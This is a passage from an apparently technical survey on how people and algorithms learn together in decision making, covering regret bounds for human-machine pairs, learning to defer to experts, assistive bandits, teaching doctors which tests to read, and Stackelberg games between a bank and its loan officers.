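In other words, replacing one program with another changes the average reward by the same amount whichever rule the human follows.

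Suppose a bank is thinking of replacing program A with program B. In the first two columns of the table, the program decides on small loans, which are 60% of applications, and an officer decides on large ones without seeing any advice. On small loans, A earns an average reward of 0.70 and B earns 0.80. On large loans, the officer's current rule earns 0.75 and a stricter rule earns 0.85. In the last two columns, the officer decides on every application after seeing the program's score. A high score means a risky applicant under A and a safe one under B, but the officer has to find this out.

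| | Divided work, current rule | Divided work, stricter rule | Score read as "high is risky" | Score read as "high is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Program B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Gain from B | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.42 | +0.43 |

Independence holds when the bank divides the work but fails when the officer reads a score. Without it, two separate learners can get stuck on a pair of choices that isn't the best. If they have settled on program A and the reading "high is risky", they earn 0.72 per case. Changing only the program lowers this to 0.30, and changing only the reading lowers it to 0.35. Neither learner has a reason to change alone, yet together they earn 0.06 less per case than the best pair, or 6,000 less over 100,000 cases.

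The definition requires more than agreement about which program is better. If B gained 0.06 under one rule and 0.01 under the other, it would be better under both, but independence would still fail.

The proof of the regret bound splits the pair's loss in each case into a part due to the machine's policy and a part due to the human's. The machine's part is harder to handle because it compares programs as they would perform alongside the best human rule, which the human may not have found yet. Under independence, the difference in performance between two programs is the same with the human's current rule as with the best one, so the machine can learn it from the rewards it receives.

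Each side can then run EXP4 alone, with the machine treating its recommendations as actions. The rewards on each side shift as the other side learns, but this does no harm, because EXP4's guarantee holds even if an adversary sets the rewards. With R possible recommendations, the machine's part is at most √(2TR ln N₁) and the human's at most √(2TK ln N₂). The total is therefore at most

√(8T max(K, R) ln(max(N₁, N₂))).

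For the same numbers and two possible recommendations, this bound is about 3,320, which is less than a twentieth of the bound for P2-EXP4 and not far above the 2,350 for a pair with shared information and known policies.

The argument still holds with some interaction. If the best program's advantage over each alternative is at most twice as large under the best human rule as under any other rule, the machine's part of the bound at most doubles. Bordt and von Luxburg leave open which weaker conditions would allow efficient learning in general.

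The bound is much worse when there are many possible recommendations. With a thousand, it is 74,300, the same as for P2-EXP4 with a thousand programs. A program that can highlight any part of an image can make far more than a thousand recommendations, so independence would not make its task easy.

### Dividing the cases by a fixed rule

The bank's division by loan size is a fixed allocation rule, meaning a rule that settles in advance who decides which cases. The average reward is then the sum of two terms:

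(machine's share of cases × its average reward on them) + (human's share × the human's average reward on them)

A new program changes only the first term and a new human rule changes only the second, so independence follows. Bordt and von Luxburg show that this holds whatever information the allocation rule uses. For example, a loan officer could talk to each applicant before deciding whether to leave the application to the program, provided the officer always applies the same criteria. But the officer must then accept the program's decision, because overriding some of its decisions would make the program's value depend on the officer's judgment again.

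The guarantee no longer holds if the bank learns the allocation rule at the same time. Suppose program A earns 0.70 on every kind of loan, while B earns 0.80 on small loans and 0.50 on large ones. Switching from A to B gains 0.06 per application if the program decides only small loans, but loses 0.02 if it decides all loans. The best program and the best division of cases depend on each other, so the bank again has to find a good combination. It could revise the division once a year, but each year's guarantee would cover only the programs and officer's rules under that year's division.

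Under a fixed division of cases, the officers handling large loans also get no score from the program, so nobody learns whether one would have helped them. Independence is easiest to achieve when the person and the program work on different cases, a much simpler arrangement than the one in a courtroom.

### Learning to defer to a fixed human

In learning to defer, the program learns which cases to pass to a human, who decides them without its advice. For the other cases, it takes one of the K actions itself. Despite the rule against learning the division, independence holds here because the method assumes that the human does not change. With only one human policy, the gain from a new program cannot depend on which policy the human follows.

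Deferral counts as one more recommendation, so Bordt and von Luxburg's bound becomes √(8T(K+1) ln N₁). With two actions, a thousand machine policies and 100,000 cases, that is about 4,070. Half of that allows for learning by the human, which a fixed human doesn't do, so the proof gives about 2,040.

Most deferral systems learn from past records. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the ideal rule, which is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right about the case than the program's most probable answer is. If the program is 80% sure of its answer and the expert gets 85% of such cases right, the program should defer. Applying this rule requires records that contain both the expert's answers and the correct answers. In 2026, several groups published methods that instead learn during use, from whatever feedback deferral provides.

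*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a program whose pool of experts changes from case to case, as it does when doctors work shifts. The program either answers or picks an available expert, and it learns only whether the chosen answer was correct. If the program answers wrongly, it gets no information about the right answer or whether an expert would have known it. To keep learning, it sometimes picks at random among all the answers and experts. It does this in 10% of cases around the thousandth case and still in 2% around the hundred-thousandth.

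The program's regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), measured against the best single deferral rule of a simple linear form. The bound also includes a factor equal to the number of answers plus the number of experts, raised to the power 3/2, which is about 19 with four answers and three experts. In one test, the program sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories, which changed over time, and guessed on the others. The program mostly picked experts who were right about the articles it sent them.

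Dang and colleagues also prove a better rate, √T, when the scores are concentrated, meaning that in every case one option holds at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score (99.7% for 100,000 cases). This condition is restrictive because of how the options are scored. The scores of the possible answers are their probabilities, which add up to 1, while an expert's score is 1 minus the expected cost of asking. A cheap and reliable expert therefore has a score close to 1 and about doubles the total, so no option can hold much more than half of it. The condition can hold only if one answer is almost certain and the available experts are nearly worthless or absent, and then there is little reason to defer. Dang and colleagues do not say that their own data meet the condition.

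### Correcting the expert's answer

Standard deferral uses the expert's answer unchanged. This wastes the knowledge of an expert whose errors are predictable, such as a forecaster who tracks temperature changes well but is always three degrees too high. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) have the program learn a correction for each expert. Before requesting an answer, the program chooses both the expert and the formula it will apply to the answer.

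Their method must avoid a mistake much like the lender's. While the correction is still poor, the corrected answers are poor too, so the expert doesn't seem worth the fee. If the program then stops asking, it gets no more answers to help it improve the correction. The method therefore adds a bonus for experts whose corrected answers could still turn out well, and gives less weight to results from cases where it was very uncertain. Its regret grows at most like √T × log(T+1) if simple linear models describe the best corrections and the errors that remain after them, and if the program sees the true outcome of every case.

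On four streams of weather and synthetic data, the method's total loss, including fees, was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the answers unchanged. Most of the gain probably came from the corrections, because when Montreuil and colleagues combined the same corrections with other ways of choosing whom to ask, their own way of choosing did no better on three of the four streams.

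The experts in these tests were prediction models and simulated sensors. The theory also assumes that asking the experts changes neither their answers nor the outcome. A thermometer meets this assumption, but a property appraiser who learns that the bank always takes 5% off their valuations may start adding 5%. In a court, the method would reverse the order of authority, because software would adjust the judge's decision.

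### Waiting for overloaded experts

Experts also take time to answer, and every case a program defers lengthens the wait for the others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers questions and reports one of K levels of confidence. It can send a question to a queue for expert review. Feedback on whether its own answer was right arrives only for the questions it defers, and only once the expert has reviewed them.

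Here the dangerous mistake is too much optimism, the opposite of the lender's mistake. Suppose the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to find the answers correct. A program that uses the plain average then accepts all later answers at that level, so no review ever corrects the estimate. The method of Saketos and colleagues uses a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy still compatible with the reviews so far. It defers often at first and less as evidence accumulates.

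The method also weighs the risk of a wrong answer against the burden of review, including the delay that one more case imposes on later ones. Saketos and colleagues tested it with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round a case waits, and with experts who could complete a review in 35% of rounds. With these penalties, an answer that has more than about a 69% chance of being right is never worth deferring, even when the queue is empty. As the queue grows, the best policy accepts less reliable answers.

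In the worst case, regret grows like √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. It grows only like K log T if the accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the point where deferring becomes worthwhile. Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can achieve substantially better rates.

They also show why learning during use can be worthwhile. On a set of medical exam questions, the confidence of two small language models was a poor guide to their accuracy. One of them was right only 79% of the time even when all twenty of its attempts at a question agreed. A rule that trusted the models' confidence had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. But the theory assumes that experts are always right, however long the queue, when in practice tired or hurried people make mistakes.

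### How fixed is the human?

People's accuracy changes over a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. They propose a deferral system in which a neural network tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and sends the expert fewer cases when the record worsens. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it outperformed ordinary deferral on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The method depends on quick feedback. A court may not know for months whether a release decision turned out well, so it could not use that decision to adjust which cases it defers later that day.

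The theory can still hold under this kind of drift, because EXP4 allows rewards to change for outside reasons. The problem is more serious when the program's own choices change the human. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* accounts for one such effect by making the expert's accuracy depend on how much work they have already done, so each case the program defers affects how well the expert handles the next.

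The mix of cases a person sees can matter as much as the number. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays where only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs, so the human would see collapsed lungs far more often than in the full set. They then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, all from a pool that a program had deferred. People correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these made up a tenth of the images, 72% when they made up half, and 62% when they made up nine-tenths.

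Pesenti and colleagues think that people began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, as students do in a multiple-choice exam when the answer is repeatedly "C". The participants were not astronomers and received no feedback, so trained staff might do better. Still, the experiment is direct evidence against the assumption that a person's accuracy stays the same regardless of which cases a program sends.

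People's accuracy also depends on what they are told about the program. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed people difficult wildlife-camera photographs that a program had deferred to humans, and asked whether an animal was present. People were most accurate when they were told that the program had deferred but not what it had predicted. Developers often estimate human accuracy from records made by people who did not know they would be working with a program, so those estimates may be wrong once the system is in use.

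This arrangement fits a pretrial court badly. A fixed human is a poor assumption there, and the judge hears every case, so the program decides none alone. A score's value also depends on how the judge reads it alongside the evidence. The short list of programs in P2-EXP4 is the closer model for a court that wants to compare several scores or ways of presenting them.

A bank is a better fit. It can let software decide small loans and give large ones to experienced officers, whose habits may change little over a few months. But if the bank starts sending officers only the doubtful applications, it should not expect the officers to perform as they did on the old mix of loans.

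A bank can also test for independence directly. It tries two programs with two sets of instructions for officers, in all four combinations, and compares the gain from the new program under each set of instructions. This takes more data than comparing two programs. If about three-quarters of decisions succeed, the bank needs about 2,350 applications in each combination, or 9,400 in all, to detect a difference of five percentage points between the gains. A large consumer lender could collect that many quickly, but a county court could need years.

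## Advising a person who is still learning

A person who is learning changes in a direction that an adviser can partly predict and influence. Most deferral methods instead treat any change in the person as a disturbance to track or limit. In the models below, an algorithm explores to help the person learn which options are good or how to read a piece of evidence.

### Helping someone whose rewards are hidden

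Suppose a program sets a daily exercise for a patient with back pain, and only the patient feels whether it helped. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this kind of situation. Each round has three steps:

1. The person requests an option, based on the options tried so far and their rewards.
2. The machine sees the request and chooses that option or a different one.
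3. The person sees the machine's choice and receives the reward, which the machine does not see.

The machine has the last word here, unlike in a courtroom, but it has to infer everything about the rewards from the person's requests.

A person who already knows what they want is easy to help. If they make some random mistakes but request the best option more often than any other, the machine can choose whatever they have requested most. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the two work together. Suppose a patient requests the best of four exercises on 70% of days and each of the others on 10%, and the others are worse by 0.2 a day. The bound Chan and colleagues prove then limits total regret to about 2.2. The regret of a single learner who starts without this knowledge keeps growing, at least as fast as log T.

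The same rule can fail if the patient is still learning. If the best exercise fails on its first trial, a greedy patient may start requesting a different one, which the machine soon counts as the favorite. The patient then gets no new evidence about the better exercise, and every further request strengthens the machine's mistaken count. This is the lender's mistake, now reinforced by both the patient and the machine. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair can get stuck this way with positive probability, so their average loss does not shrink to zero.

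The machine can prevent this by exploring on the patient's behalf. It assigns each exercise on a fixed schedule, less and less often but without ever stopping, and on all other days it assigns the exercise the patient has requested most. The average loss then shrinks to zero as long as the patient requests the exercise with the best record more often than any other. This method helps people who experiment too little as well as those who make many random mistakes.

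### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Some people who do not meet that condition are even easier to help. One example is a patient who follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, requesting the same exercise again if it helped yesterday and otherwise picking a different one at random. This rule works poorly for a patient learning alone. With two exercises that help on 80% and 40% of days, the patient would do the worse one on a quarter of days and, in the long run, be helped on only 70% of days instead of 80%.

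If the machine has the rule, however, it can tell from each request whether the previous day's exercise helped, because the person repeats a request only when it did. The machine therefore has the full record of rewards and can run any standard bandit method on it. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and machine together can match the lowest regret possible for a single learner who sees the rewards directly.

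A more careful patient, who averages over many days, makes better requests but reveals less about each day's result. Chan and colleagues also prove that any machine needs at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information from the person's requests to pick the best of N options with an error rate of at most f. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With 16 options and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 2.8 bits. The machine must also make sure the person tries enough options, because nobody can communicate a reward they have not experienced.

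Win-stay-lose-shift works like a code that two players could agree on in advance, but it requires no agreement. It works only if each reward is either good or bad and the machine has the right model of the person.

### Simulations with five kinds of learner

Chan and colleagues tested how much the right model matters. They trained neural networks to assist simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds, with rewards of 0 or 1. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward.

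| Simulated person | Assistant with the right model of the person | Assistant that assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each option with the probability that it is the best one | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Noisy upper confidence bound, a rule that researchers use to model human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
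| Gittins index, a near-optimal rule for a single learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from assistance. Its regret fell from about 7 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The near-optimal learner had little to gain, and it did slightly worse with assistance even when the assistant had the right model. This loss came from imperfect training, since an assistant can always avoid doing harm by granting every request. Across a wider set of learners, those whose first five choices revealed more about the best option had lower regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

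The last column matters to designers because many recommendation systems assume that people choose what they like, apart from random mistakes. That assumption left four of the five learners worse off than they were with no assistance. Assuming the wrong kind of learning was often harmful too. For example, an assistant trained for Thompson sampling left the mostly greedy person 2.18 worse off. The safest choice was an assistant trained for the mostly greedy person, which helped all four of the learners with room to improve.

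In another version, the machine either acts itself or lets the person act, and it learns about the person only when the person acts. The trained assistants usually tried the options evenly at first so that the person could learn, then watched what the person chose, and finally kept choosing the option that seemed best. Win-stay-lose-shift is less useful here, because the person can use an option as a signal only by actually taking it.

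Even a correct model of the person may help only a little. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), the simulated person dislikes risk, and the machine sees the kind of reward but not how much the person values it. When the riskier option was better, the person earned 82.0 alone and 84.1 with the machine, a difference that was not statistically significant. An unbiased learner earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, the machine's correction lowered the person's earnings from 161.4 to 159.2, because the bias had been useful there.

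### Advice as teaching

In medicine or lending, the algorithm often has better statistics than the person, who has to learn what the evidence means. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor sees. The doctor predicts the patient's risk from the results. The true risk is a weighted sum of all the test results, but the doctor starts with some wrong weights. Each time the doctor sees a test, their weight for it moves closer to the true one. The algorithm knows the true weights, the doctor's weights and how fast the doctor learns.

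If a test has true weight w and the doctor gives it weight h, showing it reduces the average squared error of the prediction by

w² − (w − h)².

The first term measures how informative the test is, and the second how badly the doctor misreads it. When w is positive, showing the test helps only if h is between 0 and 2w. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Reduction in error from showing it |
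|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.04 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.15 | +0.0075 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should show B and C and hide A, the most informative test, because the doctor overreacts to it. The error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if the doctor sees all three.

Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm keeps hiding A, the error stays at 0.09 for every later patient. If it shows all three tests from the start, the first patient's prediction is much worse but all later predictions are perfect. After three patients, showing all three tests has the lower total error.

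The algorithm gives each patient d times as much weight as the one before, where d is a discount factor below 1. This weighting is also right if the collaboration has a probability of 1 − d of ending after each patient. With this fast-learning doctor, showing A is worthwhile if d is above 0.64. If each use removes only a tenth of the doctor's error, d must be above about 0.90.

### Why a constant selection is enough for independent features

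Noti and colleagues prove that, when test results are statistically independent, some fixed selection of tests is at least as good as any plan that changes the selection over time. Starting with tests that the doctor understands and moving on to harder ones later is then no better than the best fixed selection.

Suppose the algorithm plans to show the doctor set X today and set Y from tomorrow on. If delaying Y by a day is worthwhile today, it will be at least as worthwhile tomorrow, because the doctor will by then be better at reading X and no better at reading the tests that are only in Y. The same is true on every later day, so the algorithm should never switch to Y. If delaying Y is not worthwhile, the algorithm should start with Y.

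The best selection is also easy to find. The algorithm calculates each test's total discounted benefit, taking into account the doctor's early mistakes, and picks the tests with the highest positive totals up to the number allowed. The best selection is more informative when the algorithm is more patient or the doctor learns faster. If the algorithm is patient enough, the best selection consists of the most informative tests, however badly the doctor reads them at first.

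### Correlated features

Test results are rarely independent. A doctor who sees a high temperature can guess that other signs of infection are probably present. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026), the doctor estimates each missing result from the visible ones and then applies their own weight to the estimate. A wrong weight therefore distorts every prediction, whereas in the model with independent tests it does no harm as long as the test stays hidden.

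For example, suppose the true risk depends only on test 1, and the doctor weights it correctly but wrongly believes that a high result on test 2 lowers the risk. The two tests have a correlation of 0.8, so when the doctor sees a high result on test 1, they assume that test 2 is high as well and adjust the risk downward. If seeing test 2 once is enough to correct the belief, the algorithm should show test 2 once and test 1 from then on. A constant selection must either always show test 1, which leaves the wrong belief in place, or always show test 2, which is less useful. Guan and colleagues use a version of this example to prove that the best constant selection can be arbitrarily worse than the best changing one as d approaches 1. In the example here, with d = 0.99 and no random noise, the best constant selection's loss is at least 26 times that of the best changing one. With a correlation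 of only 0.15, the same calculation guarantees only that it is at least 1.1 times as large.

They also calculate how strong the correlation must be before variation pays. In this case, there are two equally important tests with correlation ρ, the algorithm can show one test per patient, and the doctor starts out giving both a weight of zero. Each time the doctor sees a test, their error in its weight shrinks by a factor of a, so a = 2 means that it halves. The algorithm should alternate between the tests if ρ is above

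ρ* = √((1 − d) / (1 − d/a²))

and otherwise always show the same one.

Comparing two orders of showing the tests explains the formula. Let the doctor's errors in the two weights be e₁ and e₂, with e₂ the larger. Showing test 1 adds an avoidable loss of (e₁ + ρe₂)², because the doctor also misweights the estimate of test 2. The doctor ends up knowing the same whether the algorithm shows test 2 today and test 1 tomorrow or the reverse. Starting with test 2, the less familiar one, increases today's loss by (1 − ρ²)(e₂² − e₁²) and reduces tomorrow's loss by d(1 − ρ²/a²)(e₂² − e₁²). The reduction exceeds the increase exactly when ρ is above ρ*.

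| Error left after each showing | Threshold ρ* at d = 0.9 | Threshold ρ* at d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a = 2) | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 91% (a = 1.1) | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 95% (a = 1.05) | 0.74 | 0.31 |

A patient adviser should therefore vary the tests even when the correlation is weak, especially if the doctor learns fast, but the gain is small near the threshold. At a correlation of 0.15, with a = 2, d = 0.99 and no random noise, always showing the same test gives a total loss less than 1% higher than alternating does. The loss is about 8% higher at a correlation of 0.3, and 2.4 times as large at 0.8.

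### Varying first, then committing

In this symmetric case, the algorithm alternates forever because both tests remain equally useful. Usually, though, one selection is best in the long run, and Guan and colleagues prove that the best policy then varies the tests for a limited time before always showing that selection. This resembles explore-then-commit, but here the algorithm explores to teach the doctor rather than to measure rewards.

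In one simulated case with two tests and a slow learner, the best policy didn't vary the tests for correlations up to 0.5. It varied them for 49 patients at 0.6 and for more than 150 at 0.99. The teaching phase was much shorter when the doctor could see two tests out of three, because the doctor then learned more from each patient. Finding the exact best policy is computationally intractable when there are many tests, but with two, planning only 120 patients ahead gave at least 99% of the best performance over 600 patients.

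The result depends on a questionable assumption about how doctors learn. In the model, a doctor who sees test 1 learns its true weight, separate from that of test 2. But a doctor might instead remember how patients with high results on test 1 turned out. Those patients also tended to have high results on test 2, so this experience already includes test 2's contribution. The doctor would then learn the best weight for someone who sees only test 1. In the example with two equally important tests, the algorithm would therefore have no reason to alternate. Guan and colleagues leave learning about unseen tests to future work.

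In both models, the doctor also learns only on live patients, so the first patients get worse care while the doctor is being taught. Because the algorithm already has the true weights, a hospital could instead have its doctors practice on old records with known outcomes, without putting patients at risk.

### What experiments with people show

People seem to learn from advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that each of 50 defendants would miss court or commit a new crime if released. In one group, people first gave their own estimate, and a program then showed them an algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that the algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than theirs. These people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62% of cases, compared with 58% for people who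 always saw the algorithm's estimate after giving their own and 52% for people who never saw it.

Imitation cannot fully explain the difference. The estimates of people who always got advice had the distribution most like the algorithm's, but they were less often as accurate as those of the selective group. Effort may explain part of the difference, because people who know they can always revise their first estimate have less reason to make it carefully. But people who never got advice had no chance to revise and still did worst, which suggests that the other groups did learn something.

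Designing advice so that people learn from it has proved harder. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people choose exercise plans for fictitious characters. For each question, a program could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, advice on request, or nothing. The researchers used data from 142 people to train policies that chose among these options. They trained some policies to improve accuracy on the current question and others to improve scores on later questions that people answered without help.

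In both experiments, people using the policies trained for accuracy answered more questions correctly than people who always got a recommendation with an explanation, mainly because the program withheld advice when the AI was likely to be wrong. In the first experiment, with 316 people, those less inclined to effortful thinking learned more from the policy trained for learning than from the one trained for accuracy. This difference did not appear in the second experiment, with 964 people, and the learning policy did not clearly beat a constant recommendation with an explanation in either experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people got too little practice in the second experiment, which had 15 assisted questions instead of 21.

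The second experiment did show some evidence of a trade-off between accuracy now and learning later. Among people less inclined to effortful thinking, those who always got an explanation without a recommendation learned more than those who got both, but also followed the AI's mistakes more often. Its sessions took about 14 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about a doctor who uses a program for years.

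These experiments support only the general claims that people can learn from advice and that its form matters. They did not test whether a person's error shrinks steadily with each exposure, which both feature-selection models assume. Guan and colleagues' assumption that people estimate hidden results correctly is also untested. Their method still worked fairly well in simulations when the algorithm used incorrect values for the doctor's behavior. A 50% error in the doctor's learning speed reduced performance by only 1.5%, while a 50% error in how the doctor fills in missing results reduced it by 19%. But the simulated doctor always learned in the way the method assumes, so these tests cannot show how well the method would work if real doctors learn differently.

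All the learners in the assistive bandit studies were simulated as well. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also used algorithms as learners, but they take one assumption from behavioral research, that a person's confidence has only a few distinct levels.

There is little evidence about real learners, so a hospital that wants its program to teach doctors should measure whether it does. For instance, the hospital could ask doctors to judge old cases without the program, once before they start using it and again some months later.

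## Learning when person and machine want different things

So far, the person and the program have shared one reward, but their interests often differ. A streaming service earns more when people watch longer, while its users may want to watch less. A bank wants its loans repaid, but its loan officers also want to get through their work. A patient choosing a drug wants the best treatment now and gains nothing from what later patients will learn from the result.

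### Stackelberg games

In a Stackelberg game, a leader acts first, and a follower sees the action and responds. Each has their own reward. If both know all the rewards, the standard prediction is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower responds to any action in the way that maximizes the follower's reward, and the leader picks the action that maximizes the leader's reward given those responses.

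In *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues study a repeated Stackelberg game in which neither side knows the rewards at the start. After each round, each side sees only its own reward, with random noise. They measure each side's regret against what it would earn in equilibrium.

Suppose a bank's program sends a loan officer either a brief or a detailed report on each applicant. The officer then decides whether to check the applicant's documents. The bank's reward depends on how the loan turns out, while the officer's depends on pay and effort.

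| | Officer checks | Officer skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Brief report | bank 0.6, officer 0.001 | bank 0.2, officer 0 |
| Detailed report | bank 0.5, officer 0.6 | bank 0.4, officer 0.4 |

After a brief report, the officer gains only 0.001 by checking. In equilibrium the bank therefore sends brief reports and earns 0.6, while the officer earns 0.001. If skipping the check after a brief report gave the officer 0.002 instead of 0, the officer would skip it, and a brief report would earn the bank only 0.2. The bank would then send detailed reports in equilibrium and earn 0.5, while the officer would earn 0.6.

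The two versions are almost impossible to tell apart: if single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, as in the model, the officer needs about 16 million trials of each reply to learn which reply is better. Until then, the bank and the officer have to behave the same way in both versions, and no behavior is good in both. In the first version, the bank loses at least 0.1 relative to its equilibrium reward in every round that does not combine a brief report with a check. In the second, the officer loses about 0.6 in every round that does combine them. The best compromise is to use this combination in one round out of seven, but one side still loses about 0.086 per round on average in one of the versions.

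In a game of any length, the officer's rewards can be close enough together to cause this problem. Donahue and colleagues prove that, for any pair of learning algorithms, there is a game in which at least one side's regret grows in proportion to T. This is true even if a single learner chooses both actions and sees both rewards, so better communication would not solve the problem. The bank could change the rewards. A bonus of 0.05 for checking would let the officer find the better reply after trying each one about 6,000 times, and leave the bank with 0.55 per round.

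### A benchmark that tolerates errors

Donahue and colleagues propose a lower benchmark, which allows for the other side's small mistakes. For an error of size ε, they count a reply as acceptable if it earns the follower within ε of the best reply. The leader's benchmark is the smallest value, over all ε up to some limit, of

(the most the leader can guarantee if the follower may give any acceptable reply) + ε.

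Adding ε keeps the benchmark from becoming too lenient when it allows for large errors. The follower's benchmark is similar. Under it, the leader may choose any action that could turn out well for the leader if the follower gives an acceptable reply.

In the first version of the bank's game, an error of 0.001 makes both replies to a brief report acceptable. A brief report then guarantees the bank only 0.2, while a detailed one guarantees 0.5, so the bank's benchmark falls from 0.6 to 0.501. In the second version, the officer's benchmark falls from 0.6 to 0.003, because a bank that hopes for a check might reasonably send brief reports. If the bank always sends detailed reports and the officer always checks, both now have at most a tiny regret in either version. But an officer who earned only 0.003 per round in the second version would have no regret, so low regret does not mean the officer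 is doing well.

Both sides can keep their regret against this benchmark to the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the number of options, and no pair of algorithms can guarantee a better rate. For 100,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 2,150, compared with about 320 for √T. A single learner needs precise estimates only of the options that are nearly best. Here, the two sides may also need to estimate precisely how much the follower gains from a reply that is very bad for the leader. Detecting a difference of δ takes about 1/δ² trials, and in the game used for the proof the leader loses about 0.5 in each trial. Without those trials, one side may lose about δ in every round. When δ is about T^(−1/3), the total loss is about T^(2/3) in either case.

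### Why the leader should wait

Two learners who both use explore-then-commit can do badly even without a conflict of interest. Donahue and colleagues prove this with a game that has the following rewards, here applied to the bank:

| | Officer checks | Officer skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Brief report | bank 0.6, officer 0.4 | bank 0.2, officer 0 |
| Detailed report | bank 0.5, officer 0.3 | bank 0.4, officer 0.2 |

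The officer's reward is always 0.2 less than the bank's, so both do best with a brief report and a check. But while still exploring, the officer checks only half the time. The bank therefore sees an average reward of 0.40 from brief reports and 0.45 from detailed ones. If the bank commits at this point, it will keep sending detailed reports. The officer later settles on checking, and in every remaining round each side earns 0.1 less than it would with a brief report and a check.

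The remedy is for the leader to try each action many times while the follower learns how to reply, discard the results from this period, and only then compare its actions. This period must last on the order of T^(2/3) rounds. The follower can use any algorithm whose errors are reliably small by the end of it. Explore-then-commit qualifies, but UCB probably does not, because it may still return to a poor reply later.

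The leader does not have to wait if both sides agree on which outcomes differ substantially. Let L be the largest ratio between the two sides' differences in reward, over all pairs of outcomes. L is 1 in the second table and 400 in the first, where skipping the check after a brief report lowers the bank's reward by 0.4 and the officer's by 0.001. A leader who knows an upper limit on L can start learning immediately, using a UCB method with confidence ranges widened in proportion to L. Both sides' regret then grows at most like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, even when measured against the original equilibrium. But this regret bound is multiplied by L for the leader and L² for the follower, so it is useless when L is 400.

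Regret of order √T is also possible against an even lower benchmark, which allows for each side's own errors as well as the other's. The rate is faster because this benchmark is much weaker. In the first version of the bank's game, it is 0.201 for the bank, although the bank could safely earn 0.5 by sending detailed reports.

### People who explore too little

The loan officer decides every round and so has a reason to experiment, but drivers, patients and shoppers may face a choice only once or a few times. If they can see how earlier people fared, each will usually pick whatever has done best so far. As a group, they then act like a greedy rule and can repeat the lender's mistake. Economists call this myopic social learning because each person considers only their own short-term benefit.

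*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) proves that people together explore too little even when each of them makes several decisions. Someone who will choose again has some reason to explore, but for any fixed number of decisions per person, average regret grows in proportion to the number of people.

Suppose option A works 60% of the time, and earlier users have had one success and three failures with option B. Someone who began by treating every success rate for B as equally likely would now expect it to work a third of the time. A person with two decisions to make has no reason to try B, since even a success would raise its expected rate only to 43%. A person with ten decisions would need five successes in a row before B looked better than A, and the chance of that is about 2%. So nobody tries B, and the next person faces the same evidence.

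The result covers people who care about their total reward, their best outcome or their worst one. It assumes that everyone sees the full history, that outcomes are successes or failures, and that each try carries a small penalty. It also depends on outcomes being random. If each option always gave the same reward and people cared only about the better of two tries, the first person would try both options and everyone after them would know which was better.

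### Hiding exploration among good advice

An adviser who sees everyone's results can get people to explore without paying them, if the people do not see those results themselves. This is called incentivized exploration. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) introduced the idea and used the navigation app Waze as one example. Waze can measure how fast traffic is moving on a road only if its users drive there, and its president acknowledged that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route.

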